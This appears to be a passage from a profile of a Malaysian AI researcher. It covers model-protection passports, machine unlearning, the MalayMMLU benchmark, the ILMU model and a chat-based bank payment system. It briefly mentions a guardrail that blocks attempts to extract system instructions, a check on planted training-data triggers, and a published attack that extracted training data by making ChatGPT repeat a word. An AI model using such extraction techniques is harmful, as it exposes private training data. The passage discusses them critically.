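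Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, went further by giving each customer a separate model that works only with that customer's passport. They used a chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a secret key find many inputs that give the same result. The owner can therefore issue different passports that all match one signature. In a test with five customers, each ResNet-18 model worked normally with its own passport and fell below 21% accuracy with anyone else's. With the correct passports, average accuracy was almost the same as without protection.

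Xu and colleagues report that CHIP also resists ambiguity attacks. Both they and Cui's team tested mainly on AlexNet and ResNet-18, which are far smaller than today's large language models, so these results are weak evidence that passports would protect a commercial chatbot.

### Removing data from a trained model

Chan and Fan's work on machine unlearning is about removing a person's or organisation's data from a model when they ask for it. Deleting a record from a database doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would, but that takes a lot of computing. Retraining is harder still in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without sharing their data, because they might all have to take part again.

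Three papers that Chan co-wrote remove different things from such models:

- Ferrari, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, removes the influence of a feature, meaning one part of each record, such as a person's marital status or the mouth in a photograph of a face.
- Maverick, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, lets one hospital remove the influence of its data without help from the others.
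- A 2026 paper at ICLR, another major machine learning conference, removes the influence of chosen labels, such as diagnoses, when one organisation holds the labels and others hold different information about the same people.

Ferrari works by making the model ignore the unwanted feature. The organisation that wants the removal takes its own records and adds random noise δ to that feature alone. It runs each record x through the model f with and without the noise, then calculates the model's sensitivity to the feature:

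sensitivity = ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

The bars measure the size of a change. If noise of size 2 changes the output by 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.3. The program averages this over many random changes and adjusts the weights to lower the average. If the same noise later changes the output by 0.02, the sensitivity has fallen to 0.01. The other organisations don't have to do anything.

Gu, Ong, Chan and Fan, who developed Ferrari, measured sensitivity to test whether the feature's influence was gone. Low sensitivity is weak evidence by itself, because the method trains the model to have it. They also tried to reconstruct private features from the model and checked whether hidden triggers planted in the training data still worked. These attacks are a better test, though a failed reconstruction doesn't rule out that a stronger attempt would succeed.

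## What has he done and said about AI in Malaysia?

Since 2023 Chan has worked on language models for Malaysia with YTL AI Labs, part of the Malaysian power and data-centre company YTL Power International. Together they built MalayMMLU, a public benchmark of school questions in Malay, and ILMU, a closed commercial model. Other researchers can inspect and use the benchmark, but Chan's main claims about ILMU are harder to check because almost all the evidence comes from its developers.

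### A benchmark in Malay

*MalayMMLU* (Poh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 0.1% of web content is in Malay, a tenth of the share for Indonesian. Language models learn largely from web text, so their training data contains little Malay. Researchers often measure a model's general knowledge in English with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Chan's group made a Malay equivalent using questions by Malaysian teachers rather than translating the English ones.

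The teachers had uploaded practice exam questions and answers to an official online platform that most Malaysian schools use. The researchers discarded near-duplicates and questions with pictures, sound, web links or non-Latin script. People with university-level Malay then checked a random sample, and a professional linguist verified the work. Since they checked only a sample, some of the official answers may still be wrong.

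This left 24,213 questions in 22 subjects, for pupils aged 7 to 17. Social science subjects such as history and geography make up 29% of them, Malay language 26%, and science, mathematics and technology only 10%. One question describes children saving their festival money in a bank and asks for a suitable proverb. The answer is "sikit-sikit lama-lama jadi bukit", or "little by little it becomes a hill".

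Poh and colleagues tested 44 models. They gave each model the question, its options and an instruction in Malay to provide only the answer. The main score is the percentage of questions for which the first token (piece of text) the model produces, normally the letter of an option, is correct.

| Model | Malay language | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.9% | 80.1% |
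| LLaMA-3.1 (70B) | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Sailor (14B), tuned for Southeast Asia | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| MaLLaM-v2 (5B), from Malaysia | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| Random guessing | 38.0% | 38.0% |

Guessing does fairly well because many questions have fewer than four options. The models did worse on questions that were longer, had more options or were for older pupils. Extra training on Southeast Asian text helped mainly in the Malay language subjects.

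An automatic language identifier labelled more than half of the questions as Indonesian, and models scored about equally well on these and the rest. Poh and colleagues suggest that skill in Indonesian probably carries over to Malay. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because all the questions were in Malay. Asking the same questions in both languages would be a better test.

The benchmark has no essays, pictures or regional dialects, but researchers outside the group have used it. *Transport and Merge* (2026), a paper on combining language models with different designs, uses it to measure knowledge in Malay.

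### From student project to commercial model

ILMU began at Universiti Malaya in early 2023, a few months after Chan returned from the science ministry. In a 2025 interview (w.media, *ILMU*), he traced it to a final-year project by three students, Lawrence Chieng, Jeraelyn Tan and Jia Xuan Tan. They wanted to study hallucination, the tendency of models such as ChatGPT to make things up. By late 2023 the work had become a larger project led by YTL AI Labs. The three students later co-wrote the MalayMMLU paper, which lists them under both the university and the company.

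The company announced an early version, Ilmu 0.1, in December 2024. According to The Star's *YTL AI Labs releases Malaysian LLM* (2024), the company said the model had passed two national school exams in Malay. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched the full version, which works with text, speech and images, in August 2025. The name is short for "Intelek Luhur Malaysia Untukmu", and "ilmu" is also the Malay word for knowledge.

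Chan, who led the university's team, told w.media that more than 100 people had contributed to ILMU, including engineers, interns and the schoolteachers who marked its exam papers. He didn't explain how the university and the company divided the work of training the model. The university team's part is clearest in two papers it wrote with company staff, one on MalayMMLU and one on a banking system.

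YTL AI Labs has since added products for the public. In September 2026, a scheme called AI Untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People") aimed to give 100,000 Malaysians aged 18 to 30 three free months of the chatbot ILMUchat Pro (Alif, *100,000 anak muda berpeluang akses ILMUchat Pro percuma*, 2026). In October, the company launched a programming tool, with RM300 of free credit for Universiti Malaya students (SoyaCincau, *YTL AI Labs launches ILMUcode, an AI coding tool for Malaysians*, 2026). In November, it launched a free homework helper based on the school syllabus (SoyaCincau, *Cikgu ILMU*, 2026).

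### Payments by chat at Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian digital bank, uses ILMU to let customers make payments by typing a request. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Chan is the paper's corresponding author, and it was presented at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing.

The bank hosts a version of ILMU with fewer than 10 billion weights. Four "agents" share this model, and each adds a small set of extra weights trained for its own job. A payment goes through these steps:

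1. The guardrails agent screens the message and blocks harmful requests or attempts to reveal the system's instructions.
2. The intent agent works out what the customer wants. For example, it classes "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as a payment. The developers trained it on about 100,000 anonymised examples, including typos and mixed languages.
3. The payment agent picks out the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference, and asks for anything missing. It can also read these details from a bill or a screenshot.
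4. The bank's software checks the balance, the transfer limits and possible money laundering.
5. The customer approves, edits or declines a summary of the payment. For larger amounts, generally above RM250, the customer also has to confirm their identity with a second method, such as a fingerprint.

The fourth agent answers general questions, after searching the bank's help material for relevant passages.

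The approval step is probably the most important safeguard against the model's mistakes. If the payment agent misreads an amount, the payment goes through only if the customer also misses the error.

Chua and colleagues reported more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. In the bank's logs, they found hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly in answers to general questions. The system works outside a laboratory, judging by its user numbers, but the developers measured the error rate themselves.

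They also used 2,000 test conversations, drafted by a language model and revised by banking experts, to compare ILMU with two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.0 models on accuracy, speed, cost, risk and language. They concluded that ILMU performed strongly. However, they put the results on a scale from 0 to 1, which doesn't show how many conversations each model handled correctly, and they used internal estimates for ILMU's running costs.

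### Training, test scores and privacy

Chan told w.media that his team and YTL AI Labs built ILMU "from scratch", whereas many national or company models start from a model someone else has trained. He said the training used "well over 100 GPU nodes", compared with about ten for MaLLaM, an earlier Malaysian model. A node is a server, usually with several graphics chips. Node counts alone don't measure the amount of training, which also depends on the chips and how long they ran.

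The claim is plausible, since a much smaller group had already trained MaLLaM from scratch. Zolkepli, Razak and colleagues (2024) reported the sizes of their three MaLLaM models (up to 5 billion weights) and the amount of training text (90 billion tokens), and released the models for others to examine. Chan gave neither figure for the main ILMU model. Chua and colleagues also describe ILMU as built from scratch, but they include Chan and YTL staff, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. There doesn't appear to be a reliable outside account of how ILMU was trained, and without its weights other researchers can't compare it directly with existing models.

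Chan also said that ILMU scored 87.2% on MalayMMLU, ahead of GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Seasia's *Malaysia unveils ILMU, Its 1st homegrown multimodal AI* reported a score of 86.98% at the launch a month earlier. GPT-4o scored 84.98% in the 2024 paper, about 540 fewer correct answers than a score of 87.2%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be luck on a test with so many questions.

The larger problem is that ILMU's developers wrote the test. Chan led the work on MalayMMLU with Foong Chee Mun, the chief executive of YTL AI Labs, according to YTL Power International's *YTL AI Labs Releases the First MalayMMLU*. The questions are public, so they could have entered ILMU's training data by accident. Chan also said the model's training sources included material based on the school curriculum. This is sensible for a Malaysian model, but it prepares ILMU unusually well for a test drawn from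 the same curriculum. An outside group could resolve much of this doubt by testing ILMU and its rivals on new, unpublished questions.

MaLLaM's developers found it competitive with ChatGPT 3.5 in their own tests, but its second version scored 26 percentage points below GPT-3.5 on MalayMMLU, an outside test.

YTL made more modest claims for ILMU on tests written by others. YTL Power International said in *YTL AI Labs Launches ILMU* (2025) that ILMU matched GPT-4o at following complex instructions and did better than Llama 3.1 on practical requests. MalayMMLU also does not test several abilities that YTL advertises, including speech, images and the Kelantanese dialect.

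Chan's privacy claim is the weakest of the three. He said that training turns data into weights, after which the model "does not store or expose raw training data", and that standard queries can't retrieve internal data. But weights can hold passages that a model has memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200, partly by asking it to repeat a word forever.

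This means that keeping the weights private isn't enough to prevent leaks, though it doesn't prove that ILMU leaks data. Chan's own work on machine unlearning also starts from the fact that data continues to influence a model after training. His claim would have better support if someone published an attempt to extract ILMU's training data, including the number of passages recovered.

### The case for a sovereign model

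Chan believes every country should pursue a sovereign AI model, one that its own organisations build, host and control, because "language, culture, and values are not universal". He told w.media that a model trained mostly on English, Chinese or French would never fully capture Malay, Malaysian English or the country's mix of cultures. He also wants countries to keep control of their data and depend less on foreign technology.

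MalayMMLU gives the cultural argument only limited support. GPT-4o, a general-purpose American model, came within about two points of ILMU. But MalayMMLU uses school questions, which are a poor measure of values or everyday customs. Chan's group has since built a benchmark closer to his argument, *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025), which tests models in Malay on Malaysian arts, attire, customs, entertainment, food and religion. Even if foreign models did badly on it, a country could try adapting one before paying to train its own.

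M Selvakumar, who directs the cybersecurity research centre at Universiti Sains Malaysia, shares many of Chan's reasons. He argued in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia’s homegrown AI touted as shield for security, culture, but hurdles remain* that a local model keeps data in the country and away from "foreign agendas". He thinks global models lean towards Indonesian and make mistakes about Malaysia as a result. Poh and colleagues suggest that Indonesian helps with Malay, but a model could learn the grammar from Indonesian text and still get Malaysian facts wrong.

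Selvakumar also warned about high costs, the shortage of good training data, competition from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the need for stronger safeguards. Yeoh Pei Lou, an executive director of YTL AI Labs, replied that the company aims for "depth over breadth". It plans to limit costs by concentrating on Malaysian data and uses, and to earn money from licences and subscriptions. This plan addresses part of the concern about cost, but a narrower model still has to be good enough at ordinary tasks for people to choose it over a global one. Local hosting alone also doesn't protect a system from hackers.

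The meaning of "sovereign" became less clear in March 2026, when YTL AI Labs introduced ILMU-Nemo-30B, which it built on Nemotron, a family of open models from the American chip company Nvidia. Engineers from both companies trained the model further on Malaysian data. Kamil (2026), in *YTL AI Labs, NVIDIA Partner For New AI Model*, reported a 23% improvement on MalayMMLU but gave no starting score. If the original model scored 60%, the new one could have scored about 74% if the improvement is relative, or 83% if it is in percentage points.

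ILMU-Nemo-30B runs on YTL's computers in Malaysia, so customers' data can stay in the country. YTL can also keep using the model if Nvidia stops releasing new ones. But Malaysians didn't control its original design and training, and Chan had emphasised that kind of control when he described the main ILMU model six months earlier. For ILMU-Nemo-30B, "sovereign" mostly means local hosting and adaptation. That may be enough for a business worried about where its data goes, but YTL still depends on a foreign company for the next base model unless it trains one itself.

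Chan's rule for sharing is "open where possible, closed where necessary". He would publish research and benchmarks, and restrict access to sensitive infrastructure. Aisyah (2026) reported in *YTL AI Labs lancar dataset 1.35 juta persona sintetik Malaysia* that YTL and Nvidia had published an open set of 1.35 million synthetic personas, which are invented profiles meant to reflect Malaysia's population. There are commercial and security reasons to keep ILMU's weights closed, but doing so prevents outsiders from checking many of the claims made about the model.

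### Safety and the proposed AI law

When w.media asked about safety, specifically hackers and data breaches, Chan described filters on ILMU's inputs and outputs, encrypted storage, restricted access and continuous auditing. He said users' queries don't become part of the base model's weights. He also said ILMU had shown "strong resilience" on SafetyBench, a safety benchmark, but gave no score. The interview doesn't cover long-term risks from AI or how governments should regulate it.

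Malaysia's National AI Office held a public consultation on an AI Governance Bill from 10 to 31 July 2026, ten months after that interview. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill would create a central AI authority and cover systems developed, sold or used in Malaysia, with exemptions for personal use and national security. It would ban systems intended to cause harm and set stricter rules for those that risk causing it unintentionally than for the rest. Developers and "deployers", the organisations that use their systems, would have to report incidents, including near misses. YTL AI Labs would probably count as a developer and Ryt Bank as a deployer. On 29 July, the law firm Rahmat Lim (2026) wrote that it expected the bill to reach parliament before the end of the year.
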